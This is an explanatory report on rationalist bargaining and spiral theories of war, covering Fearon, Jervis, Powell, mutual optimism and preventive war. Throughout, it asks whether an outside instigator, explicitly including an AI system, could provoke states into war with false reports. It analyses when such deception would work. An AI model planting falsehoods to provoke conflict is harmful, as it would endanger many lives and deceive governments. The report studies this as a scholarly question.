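# Bargaining and spiral theories of war, and the limits of engineered provocation

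## Why war is a puzzle, and two theories that answer it

Theories of war onset try to explain why states sometimes fight over disputes that both would have done better to settle. They also bear on when an outsider, such as a third government, an armed group or an AI system, could make two states fight. The outsider might provoke one state or give it a false belief about the other. Whether that could succeed depends on what ordinarily keeps the two states at peace and how easily that can be disrupted.

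In this report, war means sustained fighting between states with at least 1,000 battle deaths, the usual threshold in conflict data. An incident is a single threat, display or use of force by one state against another. A provocation is an act or message that makes its target more willing to use force, whether or not anyone intended that. An instigator is a third party, human or AI, that tries to make two others fight.

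Researchers in this field explain war mainly with the bargaining model, which describes it as a failed negotiation, and the spiral model, which describes it as the product of mutual fear.

### The puzzle

The bargaining model starts from a puzzle that the political scientist James Fearon set out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fighting always takes lives and money, so whatever division of land or influence a war produces, both sides would have been better off agreeing to that division beforehand. This is true even when leaders reasonably expect to gain more from a war than they lose, because they should still prefer to get the same thing without fighting. Explaining a war therefore means identifying what stopped the two sides from reaching a bargain.

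Several familiar explanations fail that test. Many writers trace war to anarchy, the absence of a world authority that could punish aggression. Fearon grants that nothing prevents a state from using force under anarchy, but this doesn't explain why a state would fight when a deal could spare it the losses of war.

### The bargaining range

In the model, two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1. Slantchev (2014), in the lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, pictures the prize as a line of territory between two capitals, with the border somewhere along it. If the states fight, A wins with probability p, and the winner takes the whole prize. War costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB.

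A's expected value for war is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − cA = p − cA, so A will accept no smaller share. B's expected value for war is 1 − p − cB, so B will let A have any share up to p + cB. The bargaining range between those limits is the set of peaceful settlements that both sides prefer to war. Its width is cA + cB, so the range exists as long as war has any cost.

If p = 0.6, cA = 0.1 and cB = 0.15, war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.25 to B, and the fighting would destroy the remaining quarter of the prize. Any peaceful split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.75 leaves both states at least as well off as war would, and any split strictly inside those limits leaves both better off. Even a state that is sure to lose has some leverage. With p = 1 and the same cA, war is worth 0.9 to A, so B might keep up to a tenth of the territory because A would gain nothing by fighting for it.

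Fearon measures the cost terms relative to what is at stake, so a state that cares intensely about the prize has a low c even if it expects to suffer badly. The terms therefore reflect resolve, a state's willingness to bear the costs of fighting, as well as casualties and money. A provocation would most naturally act on resolve.

Suppose that A holds 0.7 of the prize and B holds 0.3. Then some incident enrages B's government and public, and B's cost of war falls from 0.15 to 0.05. War is now worth 0.35 to B, so B would rather fight than accept the existing border. But the bargaining range still exists, though it has shrunk to between 0.5 and 0.65, and A can keep the peace by giving up 0.05. As Slantchev shows, at most one of the two states can be dissatisfied like this at any time, and the other can always concede enough to satisfy it. So a provocation that hardens one side changes how much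 the other must concede to keep the peace. For war to follow, something must also keep A from noticing this change, or keep the two from striking a deal that B could rely on.

This argument rests on three assumptions that Fearon considers mild. First, both states must recognise that there is some true probability of victory, even if their estimates of it differ. Second, each state must like a guaranteed half of the prize at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. Fearon allows that Hitler may have been an exception. Leaders who dislike risk make the bargaining range wider. Third, the prize must be divisible, so that a settlement can fall anywhere on the line.

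The argument seems weakest when the disputed good cannot be divided. Two princes cannot both sit on one throne, and if the only possible outcomes are 0 and 1, neither may fall inside the bargaining range. Fearon accepts this logic but doubts that it explains many wars. Most disputes have several dimensions, and states can link one issue to another or pay for what they want. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Where only two outcomes exist, the parties could in principle take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did to share out construction contracts. Nobody suggested alternating kings in the quarrel over the Spanish throne that set off the Franco-Prussian War, and Fearon admits that this would have been unworkable. But he attributes this to domestic politics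 and convention, and argues that an explanation of the war should start there. One could object that a leader who cannot compromise cares little whether the obstacle is the throne itself or public opinion. The objection has some force for predicting wars, but it does not change the structure of the argument.

### Two ways for bargaining to fail

That leaves two reasons why rational governments might miss a settlement they would both prefer. One is private information combined with a motive to misrepresent it. Each state knows things about its own strength and resolve that its rival does not. If both disclosed everything, they could see which settlements both prefer to war. But a state can win better terms by exaggerating its readiness to fight, and one with a clever war plan gains by hiding it. The rival knows this and discounts what it hears. Cheap talk, meaning messages that carry no penalty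 and bind nobody, therefore settles little, and a government that does not know its rival's limit may demand too much. In Fearon's account, ignorance alone is never enough to prevent a settlement, because states could cure it by talking if they had no reason to lie.

The other reason is a commitment problem. A settlement that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them would later have reason to break it. The standard case is a coming shift in power, but the problem can also arise when the thing in dispute would make whoever gains it stronger. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they did not trust him to stop there once he had them, and the Winter War followed. Fearon offers this only as a possible reading, but it shows how two states might understand each other's wishes well and still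 fail to settle because they cannot rely on a promise.

These two mechanisms limit what an instigator could achieve against rational governments. To start a war, the instigator would have to create or worsen an information or commitment problem, or exploit an existing one, rather than just make the governments angry or alarmed.

### Threats that frighten, concessions that embolden

The second theory starts from how governments read one another's intentions. Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, developed it in a 1976 book. He returned to it in a 1988 article, *War and Misperception*, which contrasts two models of how a misreading leads to war.

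In the spiral model, two states could settle their differences, but each sees the other as a threat. One arms or issues threats to protect itself. The other, which also wants only safety, becomes afraid and does the same. The first state takes this as confirmation of its suspicions and concludes that it was too soft. In the deterrence model, one state really is an aggressor and doubts that its opponents will fight. When they offer concessions to calm it, it sees weakness and keeps making demands until it crosses a line that they do defend. The teaching handout *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, from MIT OpenCourseWare, adds that the deterrence model involves two errors, while the spiral model involves one. The appeaser wrongly expects gratitude, and the aggressor then wrongly expects more appeasement.

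Jervis also calls these the World War I and World War II models, but he warns that neither fits the war it is named after very well. He thinks Hitler and his opponents would have fought even if they had understood each other perfectly, and he suspects that the misread intentions of July 1914 were not decisive.

The two models give opposite advice about the same event, so a government that acts on the wrong one makes war more likely. Suppose shots are fired across a disputed border and the rival moves an extra division up to it. In the spiral model, the rival moved the division because it is afraid, so the government should hold back its own troops, explain its actions, and perhaps offer an inquiry. Sending reinforcements would confirm the rival's fear. In the deterrence model, the rival moved the division as a probe. Restraint would invite another, so the government should send reinforcements.

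Which model applies depends on the particular rival, and Jervis regards the long quarrel between the two schools as mostly a disagreement about what a given state wants. The MIT OpenCourseWare handout lists conditions for choosing between threats and concessions. Threats are safest against a state that knows it is an aggressor, but conciliation is safer against an aggressor that sincerely believes it is a victim. Concessions are riskier when the other side is strong, because a strong state will tend to credit its own threats for them, and riskier still when they would add to its power. Outsiders will find the effect of a provocation hard to foresee, since the target's response will depend on which model its leaders have in mind, and those leaders may disagree.

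Jervis writes that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it, largely because leaders who know their own intentions are peaceful assume that everyone else knows it too. In 1950, as American troops advanced towards the Yalu River on the Chinese border, Secretary of State Dean Acheson saw no danger that China would intervene to defend itself, because he believed the Chinese understood that the United States was no threat to them. When China did intervene, American leaders attributed it to unremitting hostility. Richard Perle, later an assistant secretary of defense, similarly overlooked the possibility that a peaceful Soviet Union might feel threatened. He argued that the United States should build up its arms whenever Soviet intentions were in doubt, since the worst that could happen if the Soviet Union was peaceful was some wasted money.

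Rising tension is weak evidence for the spiral model. Hostility between the United States and Japan grew throughout the 1930s as each responded to the other's moves, but Jervis thinks this revealed a conflict that existed from the start. In his view, Japan would rather risk defeat than give up its dominance of China, and the United States would rather fight than accept that dominance. Historians disagree in a similar way about the Seven Years' War. Patrice Higonnet argued that nobody wanted it and that France and Britain escalated a trivial quarrel in the Ohio Valley by countering each other's moves. Geoffrey Blainey replied that mastery of North America was at stake all along, and that the first moves were small only because each side expected to win easily. Deciding between them requires knowing what each government would have accepted in a calmer moment, which the record of threats and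 counter-threats is not enough to establish.

Fearon also objects to spiral arguments. If a state arms and foresees that its rival will attack in response, spiral theorists must explain why it preferred that to a deal. If it doesn't foresee the attack, it has miscalculated, and they must explain why the two states couldn't clear the matter up by talking. The objection is fair, but Jervis answers at least part of it. In the Eastern crisis of the 1870s, Disraeli's government greatly exaggerated Russian ambitions, according to the historian Robert Seton-Watson, who thought that even the fiercest Russophobe in the cabinet would have relaxed on reading the czar's private telegrams to his ambassador. Jervis points out that if the British could have read them, the Russians could have used them to deceive the British, so the telegrams would have proved nothing. This is very close to Fearon's argument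 about misrepresentation. The two theories differ less over whether states can believe each other than over what follows when they can't, since bargaining theory focuses on the terms of a deal and spiral theory on the growth of fear.

### Kinds of war

Writers on the subject sort wars by how they begin, and the labels are easy to confuse.

A state starts a preventive war to avoid being weaker later, as Japan did against Russia in 1904, when the Trans-Siberian Railway was nearing completion. A state starts a preemptive war because it believes the enemy is about to attack. Van Evera's *Military Power and the Causes of War* gives Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 as an example. According to Levy's *Preventive War*, preemptors do not want war but feel they have no choice, while preventers want war now to avoid risking it later on worse terms.

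An accidental war begins without a decision by political leaders. Clear examples between states are very hard to find. Van Evera's illustration is Wounded Knee in 1890, a massacre within one country that began when shooting broke out while American soldiers were disarming a Lakota camp. In an inadvertent war, leaders eventually decide to fight, though they neither wanted nor expected war when the crisis began. If Higonnet is right, the Seven Years' War was inadvertent. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, its first fighting was in May 1754, when Virginians under George Washington ambushed a French party carrying a summons to leave the valley, killing ten of the party.

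The literature uses the term "accidental war" loosely. Kapitonenko (2026), in *Mistaken and Accidental Wars*, applies "accidental" to wars that grow out of escalation without a clear initial intention to fight, which this report calls inadvertent wars. The First World War was long the favourite example of an accidental war, but *The problem with accidental war* (Quackenbush, 2023) reports that modern research traces it to deliberate choices. Whether leaders choose war matters for any theory of instigation. An instigator would need only to set events moving if wars could start without anyone choosing them, but if leaders nearly always choose, the instigator has to change what they choose.

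### What the rationalist model leaves out

Fearon's model treats each state as a single rational actor that bears the costs of its own wars. In reality, leaders often leave others to bear them. Fearon calls this very important in practice but deliberately leaves it out to find out whether war could happen even without it. In the earlier example, A would accept anything above 0.5 and B would concede up to 0.75. If A's leader bears none of the war's costs and values the war itself at 0.2, because it would rally the country and save his position, his minimum rises to 0.8 and no bargain remains. Slantchev notes that a ruler who faces removal from office may gamble on war for this kind of reason.

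The basic model treats peace as free, but states often have to keep large armies to preserve a settlement. If those armies cost each side 0.15 in the same example, and a war would remove the need for them, peace would leave 0.7 to share, less than the combined 0.75 the two sides expect from war. Slantchev treats costly peace as a further reason for bargaining to fail, alongside uncertainty and commitment problems. An outsider could hardly create such a burden quickly, but two states already worn down by one would have less to lose from a war.

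Losses hurt people more than equal gains please them, and Jervis thinks that states mostly go to war because they are pessimistic about what will happen if they don't. This pessimism can distort other judgements. Leaders who see no diplomatic way out and expect their military position to decay may talk themselves into believing that they can win immediately, because otherwise they would have to admit that they have no solution. The bargaining model is compatible with such a belief but would not predict it.

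Fearon does not deny any of this, but he wants to work out the rational case first so that the irrational causes can be given their proper weight. One of his observations suggests that this weight may be considerable. If leaders reasoned as the model requires, a rival's refusal to back down would sometimes persuade them that its army was stronger than they had thought. Leaders in crises often revise their views of a rival's resolve, but Fearon knew of no clear case in which they revised their estimate of their chances of winning.

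## False beliefs about strength and resolve

In the example so far, A knew exactly how little B would settle for, because A knew how much B would lose by fighting. Governments rarely know this about a rival. Suppose that A still wins a war with probability 0.6 and still loses 0.1 by fighting, but only B knows how much B would lose. B would lose 0.05 if it is tough and 0.25 if it is soft. A makes one final offer, and B must accept it or fight.

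### A calculated risk

Fighting gives B its 0.4 chance of the prize minus the cost of war, so a tough B will accept no less than 0.35 and a soft B no less than 0.15. Only those two offers make sense for A, because anything in between is too little for a tough B and more than a soft B needs.

| A's offer | If B is soft | If B is tough |
|---|---|---|
| Safe: B gets 0.35 | B accepts, A keeps 0.65 | B accepts, A keeps 0.65 |
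| Risky: B gets 0.15 | B accepts, A keeps 0.85 | B fights, A expects 0.5 |

If A believes that B is soft with probability h, the risky offer is worth 0.85h + 0.5(1 − h), which exceeds 0.65 when h is above 3/7, or about 43%. In *Causes of War*, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) derive the general threshold for this game, (cL + cA) ÷ (cH + cA), where cA is A's cost of war and cL and cH are B's low and high costs. The threshold does not include the probability of victory, so A's willingness to make the risky offer does not depend on which side is stronger.

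Whether A takes the risk depends on how far apart B's possible costs are. If they were 0.14 and 0.16, A would have to be more than 92% sure that B was soft before it took the risk. Taylor (2024), in *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty*, finds a similar pattern in a model of a government facing an opposing group of unknown military power. The government buys peace when the uncertainty is small and risks war when it is large.

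This can end in war even if A is not mistaken about anything. If h is 0.5 and those odds are correct, the gamble is worth 0.675 to A and the safe offer is worth 0.65, so A accepts an even chance of war for an expected gain of only 0.025. A is tempted to gamble because the safe offer would give a soft B 0.2 more than B needs.

In practice the "offer" is often a seizure of territory that the other side must either tolerate or reverse by force. Louis XIV began to take territory from Spain in 1701, and Frederick the Great invaded Austrian Silesia in 1740. The historian Geoffrey Blainey, whom Baliga and Sjöström quote, thought that neither ruler expected a war to follow, but war followed in both cases.

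### What a planted falsehood would have to do

Suppose someone feeds A a false report that B is soft. The report changes A's offer only if it pushes A's estimate of the probability that B is soft past the threshold for gambling. If the report raises that estimate from 20% to 40%, A still makes the safe offer. If the estimate was already 60%, A was going to gamble anyway.

To cause war this way, the false report must also make B look weaker than it is. If it made B look tougher, A would be more likely to make the safe offer, which gives B better terms and lowers the risk of war. B must also in fact be tough, because a soft B would accept the 0.15 and lose some territory without a war. The same reasoning applies if B is the one deceived, since B will refuse an adequate offer only if it has come to underrate A. Making a rival look stronger or more hostile can still lead to war, but through fear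 of attack or of decline.

An instigator would therefore need to know roughly what A already believes and whether B is really tough. A itself has been unable to find out whether B is tough, even though it has intelligence services and a great deal at stake.

A also has a reason to check what it hears, and that reason is strongest at the threshold, where a small lie could do the most harm by tipping A into a gamble. Knowing B's true type would be worth almost 0.09 of the whole prize to A there, more than at any other value of h. A government in this position may still not investigate.

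Having only two types of B makes the threshold look sharper than it would be in reality. Fearon lets B's cost take any value. If A thinks that every cost between 0.05 and 0.25 is equally likely, its best demand is 0.675, and B fights if its cost is below 0.075, a risk of one in eight. If a false report then persuades A that B's cost might be as high as 0.35, A raises its demand to 0.725, and B fights if its cost is below 0.125. Even a modest falsehood therefore has some effect here, but it turns peace into war only if B's true cost lies between 0.075 and 0.125. B would have fought anyway if its cost were lower, and still gives in if it is higher.

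### Doubts about strength are harder to settle

When only B's cost is in doubt, a different way of bargaining can guarantee peace. Baliga and Sjöström imagine a mediator who proposes a split that matches military strength, here 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. Both types of B prefer 0.4 to fighting, and A prefers 0.6 to the 0.5 it expects from war. But A may not want to bargain this way, because making its own final offer is worth at least 0.65 to it.

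Doubt about strength is worse. Suppose that B's chance of winning is either 0.3 or 0.7, that A considers the two equally likely, and that fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.05. A strong B will accept no less than 0.65. If claiming to be strong carried no risk of war, a weak B would make the same claim and get the same terms. Guaranteeing peace would therefore leave A with 0.35, less than the 0.45 it expects from attacking. Baliga and Sjöström prove that no bargaining procedure can rule out war in such a case. By their formula, the risk in this example is at least one in three. A strong B can get better terms than a weak B only by accepting a risk of war that a weak B would not accept.

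### Why a rival's denials carry little weight

Fearon adds a stage to the game in which B, before A makes its demand, may announce anything it likes about its interests and its readiness to fight. He proves that, as long as A does not choose its demand at random, the demand and the risk of war are the same as if B had kept silent. If A demanded less after some announcements than after others, every B would make the announcement that led to the smallest demand, however ready it really was to fight, so A would learn nothing from it.

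The argument also applies to denials. If A has received a false report that B is soft, B's denial gives A little reason to doubt the report, because a soft B would deny a true report in the same words. A may be more willing to believe an outside source, depending on what that source stands to gain.

Fearon finds this pattern in July 1914. On 18 July, Gottlieb von Jagow, the German secretary of state, predicted "some blustering" from St Petersburg. Three days later, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that Russia would not accept Austrian threats or military action against Serbia, but such warnings had little effect in Berlin. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg was concealing how firmly Germany backed Austria because he did not want to look like the aggressor. He therefore avoided asking the British directly what they would do, and the British foreign secretary may not have seen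 the need for a stronger warning until 29 July.

A strong state sometimes prefers that its rival underrate it. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan knew the quality of its army better than Russia did, and its spies had learned a good deal about Russian weaknesses in the region. Sharing this information might have persuaded the tsar to compromise. But the Russians had no reason to take Japan's word for it, and explaining the war plan would have helped Russia defeat it.

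China faced the same choice in 1950. Acheson was wrongly confident that the Chinese did not feel threatened, and the United States also misjudged China's strength. According to Slantchev, the United States searched hard for signs that China would intervene in Korea. Aircraft looked for troop movements, agents watched Beijing for preparations against air raids, and allies with links to China passed on what they knew. They found nothing, and Washington took this as evidence of weakness. Meanwhile, China was moving more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea, marching them only at night. Slantchev thinks that the sight of this army would probably have kept the Americans out of the North, but it would also have exposed troops without air cover to American bombers. The Chinese leadership chose surprise. China itself created the most damaging false belief in this case, and it could hide its army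 far better than any outsider could.

### Mutual optimism

Blainey held that wars usually begin when two states disagree about their relative strength. Writers call this explanation mutual optimism, meaning that each side expects to gain more from fighting than the other is willing to concede, though they need not both expect to win.

Slantchev works out how much disagreement this takes. Suppose that A may be strong, with a high chance of victory pH, or weak, with a low chance pL. A believes with probability qA that it is strong, and B believes with probability qB that A is strong. No settlement can satisfy both if

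(qA − qB) × (pH − pL) > cA + cB.

If war costs the two sides 0.1 and 0.15, and A's chance of victory is 0.8 if it is strong and 0.4 if it is weak, disagreement rules out a deal only when A's estimate of the probability that it is strong exceeds B's by more than 0.625. If A is 80% sure that it is strong and B puts the chance at 20%, a deal still exists. If A is 90% sure and B's estimate stays the same, no deal exists. If A's two possible chances of victory were less than 0.25 apart, no disagreement could be large enough to rule out a deal. Because war is costly, a deal can still exist despite large errors in belief, and a false report prevents one only if it moves the two sides' beliefs far enough apart.

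It is less clear how two rational governments could disagree this much. Blainey blamed moods and national pride. Debs (2020) points out in *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis* that when Russia ordered general mobilisation in 1914, both its French allies and its German enemies celebrated. If each side seeks war only when it has good news about its own prospects, each should worry when the other is eager to fight.

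Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, turn this worry into a proof that mutual optimism cannot cause war between rational opponents. They begin with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the player with the higher number wins a point from the other, and each pays a small fee. Suppose Bob plays only with a 4 or more. Alice can then at best tie with a 4, so she should hold out for a 5, and Bob should do the same. But if both hold out for a 5, a 5 can only tie or lose, so each should play only with a 6. Two 6s tie and both players lose the fee, so neither ever plays, even with a 6.

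Fey and Ramsay argue that when governments have private reports on their armies, each should treat the other's willingness to fight as evidence that it has seen something encouraging. Each side should then lower its own hopes until a settlement looks better than war. The result holds even for leaders who ignore bad news. But it assumes that war happens only if both sides choose to stand firm, and that either side can obtain a settlement instead.

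Slantchev and Tarar challenge those assumptions in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), objecting that Fey and Ramsay's model lets one state impose peace on another that would rather fight. They return to the final-offer game, but now A is unsure how strong B is. They show that war breaks out only when A is confident that B is weak and B is in fact strong, so both sides are optimistic.

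Fey and Ramsay objected to models of this kind. Once B refuses, A knows that it has misjudged B and would like to improve its offer, and with a hotline it could do so. Slantchev and Tarar reply that if A could always stop a war by reopening talks, it would never concede anything, and B would have to live forever with terms worse than war. They add that A may remain too hopeful after a refusal. In their example, B might be weak, moderately strong or very strong, and A's first offer would satisfy only a weak B. When B rejects it, A rules out weakness but still thinks a moderately strong B likely enough that its next offer would be too low for a very strong one.

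Slantchev and Tarar seem to be right about real crises, since no government can force another to keep talking. But Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, show that where either side can start a war, mutual optimism is neither always necessary nor always sufficient for war. In the example with tough and soft types, A and B agree exactly on the odds of victory and may still fight, so mutual optimism is not necessary there. The dice game is still some reason to doubt that planted falsehoods cause wars. B's readiness to fight is evidence against a report that B is weak, so the report can cause a war only if A commits itself before seeing that evidence or gives it too little weight.

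Blainey noticed that leaders' spirits often sink just before a war. They may never have meant to fight, or, as Baliga and Sjöström suggest, they may have chosen war and then become less confident of the result on discovering that the enemy wanted it too. Some would now prefer peace, but saying so would reveal their weakness and make the enemy more eager to fight. If this is right, leaders do learn from each other's willingness to fight, as Fey and Ramsay say they should, but sometimes too late to use what they have learned. This explanation is hard to reconcile with Fearon's remark that he knew of no clear case of leaders in a crisis lowering their estimate of their chances.

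### Signals and battles

B can do more to correct A's belief if it is willing to send costly signals. Fearon's examples include building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, stationing soldiers abroad and making public threats that would be embarrassing to abandon. A signal is informative only if a less determined state would not copy it. In the first example, a soft B gains 0.2 by passing for tough, so it would have to lose more than that by sending the signal.

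A tough B may not think the signal worth sending. It ends up with 0.35 whether or not A believes it, because A's final offer is worth no more to it than war. B would have reason to correct A's mistake only if it expected to bargain for a share of what peace would save. Signals can also be dangerous. To show that it would fight, a state may have to take a step such as mobilisation, which is convincing partly because it raises the risk of war.

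Fearon counts limited fighting among these signals. A border clash in which one side holds its ground despite losses can therefore correct a false belief about that side's strength or resolve, as well as anger people. Someone who provokes a clash to cause anger might instead correct the false belief.

Full-scale war also corrects false beliefs about strength. Slantchev observes that most wars end while both sides could still fight, which would be odd if their only purpose was to disarm the enemy. In his account, the stronger side does better on average, both sides see this, and the weaker one lowers its demands until a settlement is possible again. Luck makes this process slow and uneven, but a war based only on a false report of weakness should lose its rationale after the first serious battles, unless the fighting has by then given the two sides new reasons to continue.

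### Statistical tests

Researchers cannot observe h, so they use substitutes for it. Older studies used the balance of power between two states or the number of great powers in the world. In *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset*, Bas and Schub (2016) consider these too imprecise and argue that states are, on average, more prudent when the outcome of a war is harder to predict. According to Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?* (2017), their measure accounts for states that might join the war, whereas earlier work looked only at the two rivals.

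If neither side can tell how a war would go, both have reason to avoid it. This is consistent with the bargaining model, in which the danger comes from information that only one side has. A secret alliance, for example, makes a state stronger than its rival realises. Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War* reports that Bas and Schub, in a separate study of such alliances, concluded that mutual optimism is a significant factor in conflict. Their finding supports the claim that hidden strength leads to war, but it is only indirect evidence about lies told by outsiders, because a secret alliance is a real source of strength.

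Domestic politics in a third country can also make it harder for rivals to judge what outside help to expect. *Domestic uncertainty, third-party resolve, and international conflict* (2018) argues that when a third party's likely response becomes harder to judge, rivals are more likely to form inconsistent estimates of it and to fight.

Schub's *Are You Certain?* uses declassified American documents from the Cold War to get closer to what leaders actually believed. He argues that certainty about an opponent's forces promotes peace when the evidence justifies it, but can make war more likely when it does not. Leaders and advisers most often claim more precision than they have when they leave the officials in charge of diplomacy out of the assessment, or when the leader has no combat experience. Records from one country in one era cannot establish how common this is, but they suggest that the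 effect of a false report depends heavily on who in the government can question it.

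## Fear of a shift in power, and preventive war

Two governments that know everything about each other's armies and intentions may still fight if one of them is about to become much stronger. In this standard commitment problem, the rising state cannot make a binding promise not to exploit its future strength, so the declining state may prefer to fight while its chances are still good.

### A promise nobody can enforce

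Suppose the prize is worth 1 in each of two periods. A war in the first period decides who holds it in both, and a war in either period reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. The declining state would win a first-period war with probability 0.6, so fighting then is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.1 to it. The rising state makes the offers, so in the second period it will concede only what the declining state could then get by fighting.

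If the declining state's chance of winning will fall to 0.3, it can expect 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 in the second period. The rising state can also hand over the whole prize in the first period, which makes peace worth up to 1.2, so the declining state accepts. If its chance will fall to 0.1, a war in the second period would be worth nothing to it, so the rising state will concede nothing then. Peace is then worth at most 1.0, and the declining state attacks in the first period. The declining state therefore attacks if its future chance of winning is below 0.2.

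This war leaves both states worse off than a deal could. The rising state expects only 0.4 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.7 from it. If it gave up the whole prize in the first period and 0.15 of it in the second, it would have 0.85 and the declining state would have 1.15. But in the second period the declining state could no longer gain by fighting, so the rising state would have no reason to hand over the 0.15.

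The political scientist Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), derives a general condition by asking what is the most that a rising state can credibly offer. It can give up all of today's prize. From the next period on, it can give up only what lies beyond the amount it will by then be able to secure for itself. If the total is less than the declining state can secure by fighting now, no offer will keep the peace. This happens when

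δM1(t + 1) − M1(t) > B − [M1(t) + M2(t)].

B is the total value of what the two states can divide, now and later. M1 is what the rising state can secure alone, M2 is what the declining state can secure alone, and δ is the weight both give to the next period. The left side measures how fast power is shifting, and the right side is what the states would save by staying at peace.

Powell also works out a case in which the states share the prize over a long future and care about later periods almost as much as the present. If war destroys a fraction d of the prize's value, and the rising state's chance of winning jumps once by Δ, war follows when Δ(1 − d) > d. The shift must therefore exceed about 11 percentage points if war destroys a tenth of the value, and about 43 points if it destroys three tenths. The two-period example needs a shift of more than 40 points even though war destroys little,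 because the first period is half of the whole future and a generous offer today can make up for a lot of later weakness.

Better information does not solve this problem and may lead to war. Powell points out that after Germany occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia, British leaders grew surer of what Hitler wanted and less willing to grant it. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really meant to annex land in the East. If Britain in the 1930s had merely been unsure how much would satisfy Hitler, it should have conceded enough once it found out.

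The same condition applies to concessions that strengthen a rival, such as Czechoslovakia's defences in 1938 or, on Fearon's reading, the islands that Stalin wanted from Finland. Powell extends it to first-strike advantages.

Speed may matter less than Powell's condition suggests. *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2015) models shifts in power over many periods and finds that a slow but persistent decline can also cause war, sometimes after a delay. According to *Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022), the most dangerous shifts are extreme but fairly unlikely.

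One could also object that the condition treats the shift as unavoidable. A rising state that foresaw an attack could abandon an arms programme or accept a demilitarised zone, and the commitment problem would never arise. This objection is good where the shift comes from a weapon, which a government can decide not to build, but weaker where it comes from population or economic growth. Even giving up a weapon reassures a rival only if the rival can verify that the weapon is gone.

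### An invented window of vulnerability

A window of vulnerability is a period in which a state expects a rival to be able to overpower it. If a real window can cause a war between well-informed governments, a false belief that a window exists might also cause one. The arithmetic shows how much a state would have to believe falsely for this to happen.

If a state correctly expects its chance of winning to fall from 0.6 to 0.3, it will keep the peace in return for 0.9 of the first-period prize. A false report that lowers its forecast to 0.25 raises its demand to 0.95 but doesn't cause a war. To cause one, the report has to lower the forecast below 0.2, where the state would demand more than the whole first-period prize. A state that expected no decline would have to come to expect a fall from 0.6 to below 0.2.

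The danger must also be close. A government that sees danger ten years away can rearm, look for allies and find out whether the danger is real. Levy thinks a rapid shift makes war more likely partly because it leaves too little time for these alternatives.

Finally, war must be able to remove the danger. If the rival could rebuild by the second period, a war now would settle only the first. War would then be worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to the declining state, compared with 1.0 for peace under the most pessimistic forecast. Levy similarly argues that the benefit of striking a weapons programme may not justify the risk if the adversary can rebuild within a few years.

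A false claim that met all these requirements would be unusually easy to check. A military programme that is large, almost finished and vulnerable to bombing normally has buildings, workers and supplies in places that the frightened government's air force would need to find. If they do not exist, the search for targets should show this. The accused state's denials would carry little weight, but it could admit inspectors.

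### When a government cannot see whether its rival is arming

Inspection sometimes fails to show whether a rival is arming. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro study a rival that chooses whether to arm in secret. The new weapons take time to build, and the other state must decide whether to attack before they are ready, whether or not it has detected the arming.

If a state could always see its rival arming and always attacked in response, the rival would not arm and there would be no war. If the weapons would shift power only a little compared with the losses from a war, the threat to attack would not be credible, and the rival could arm in peace. The danger arises when the weapons would shift power a lot and arming is hard to detect. If the rival never armed, the other state would stop attacking on suspicion, and the rival would then be tempted to arm secretly.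 If the rival always armed, the other state would always attack. So the rival sometimes arms, and the other state sometimes attacks without having found any weapons. Some of these attacks hit a rival that was not arming, even though neither government has reasoned badly.

The two-period example can show the effect of suspicion. Suppose a state believes with probability q that its rival is arming. If the rival is arming, the state's chance of winning will drop from 0.6 to 0.1 and it will get nothing in the second period. Otherwise its chance will stay at 0.6 and it will get 0.5. An offer of x today is worth x + 0.5(1 − q) to the state, and war is still worth 1.1. When q is 0.2, the rival must offer 0.7 to avoid war. When q is above 0.8, even offering the whole prize would not prevent war. A rival that is not arming and is willing to make concessions for peace can still misjudge how much to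 offer. If it offers 0.7 because it thinks q is 0.2, but q is 0.3, the state attacks.

A planted falsehood could do harm here even if it were not very convincing, as long as the innocent state did not know how suspicious its rival had become. But that state would have good reason to find out, and to reduce the suspicion by revealing its capabilities. The danger is greatest when it has some other reason to keep them secret.

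### Do declining states attack?

In *Windows of opportunity: Do states jump through them?* (1984), Richard Ned Lebow asked whether states attack while they have a temporary advantage. Often they do not. Germany might have attacked France in 1905, when France's ally Russia was losing to Japan and in the middle of a revolution, but it waited until 1914 and fought on worse terms. Levy adds that Britain let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century, and that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union or China to stop them from building nuclear weapons.

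In other cases fear of decline was clearly a major motive. German generals in 1914 expected to be able to beat Russia alone for years to come, but doubted they could win a two-front war against Russia and France after about 1917. Japan in 1941 feared running out of resources. Even so, Levy knows of no war that the preventive motive was enough to cause by itself, and prefers to call it one cause among several.

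Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956 illustrates that a feared shift in power leads to preventive war only when other conditions are present. Egypt had bought a large quantity of Czech arms the year before. The sale frightened Israeli leaders more because they already believed a second round of war with Egypt was inevitable and had failed to get arms from France or the United States. By contrast, when Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, Britain expected Germany's lead in armaments to be temporary. Levy also cites Scott Silverstone's argument that the British feared even a successful preventive war would leave a European order that nobody regarded as legitimate.

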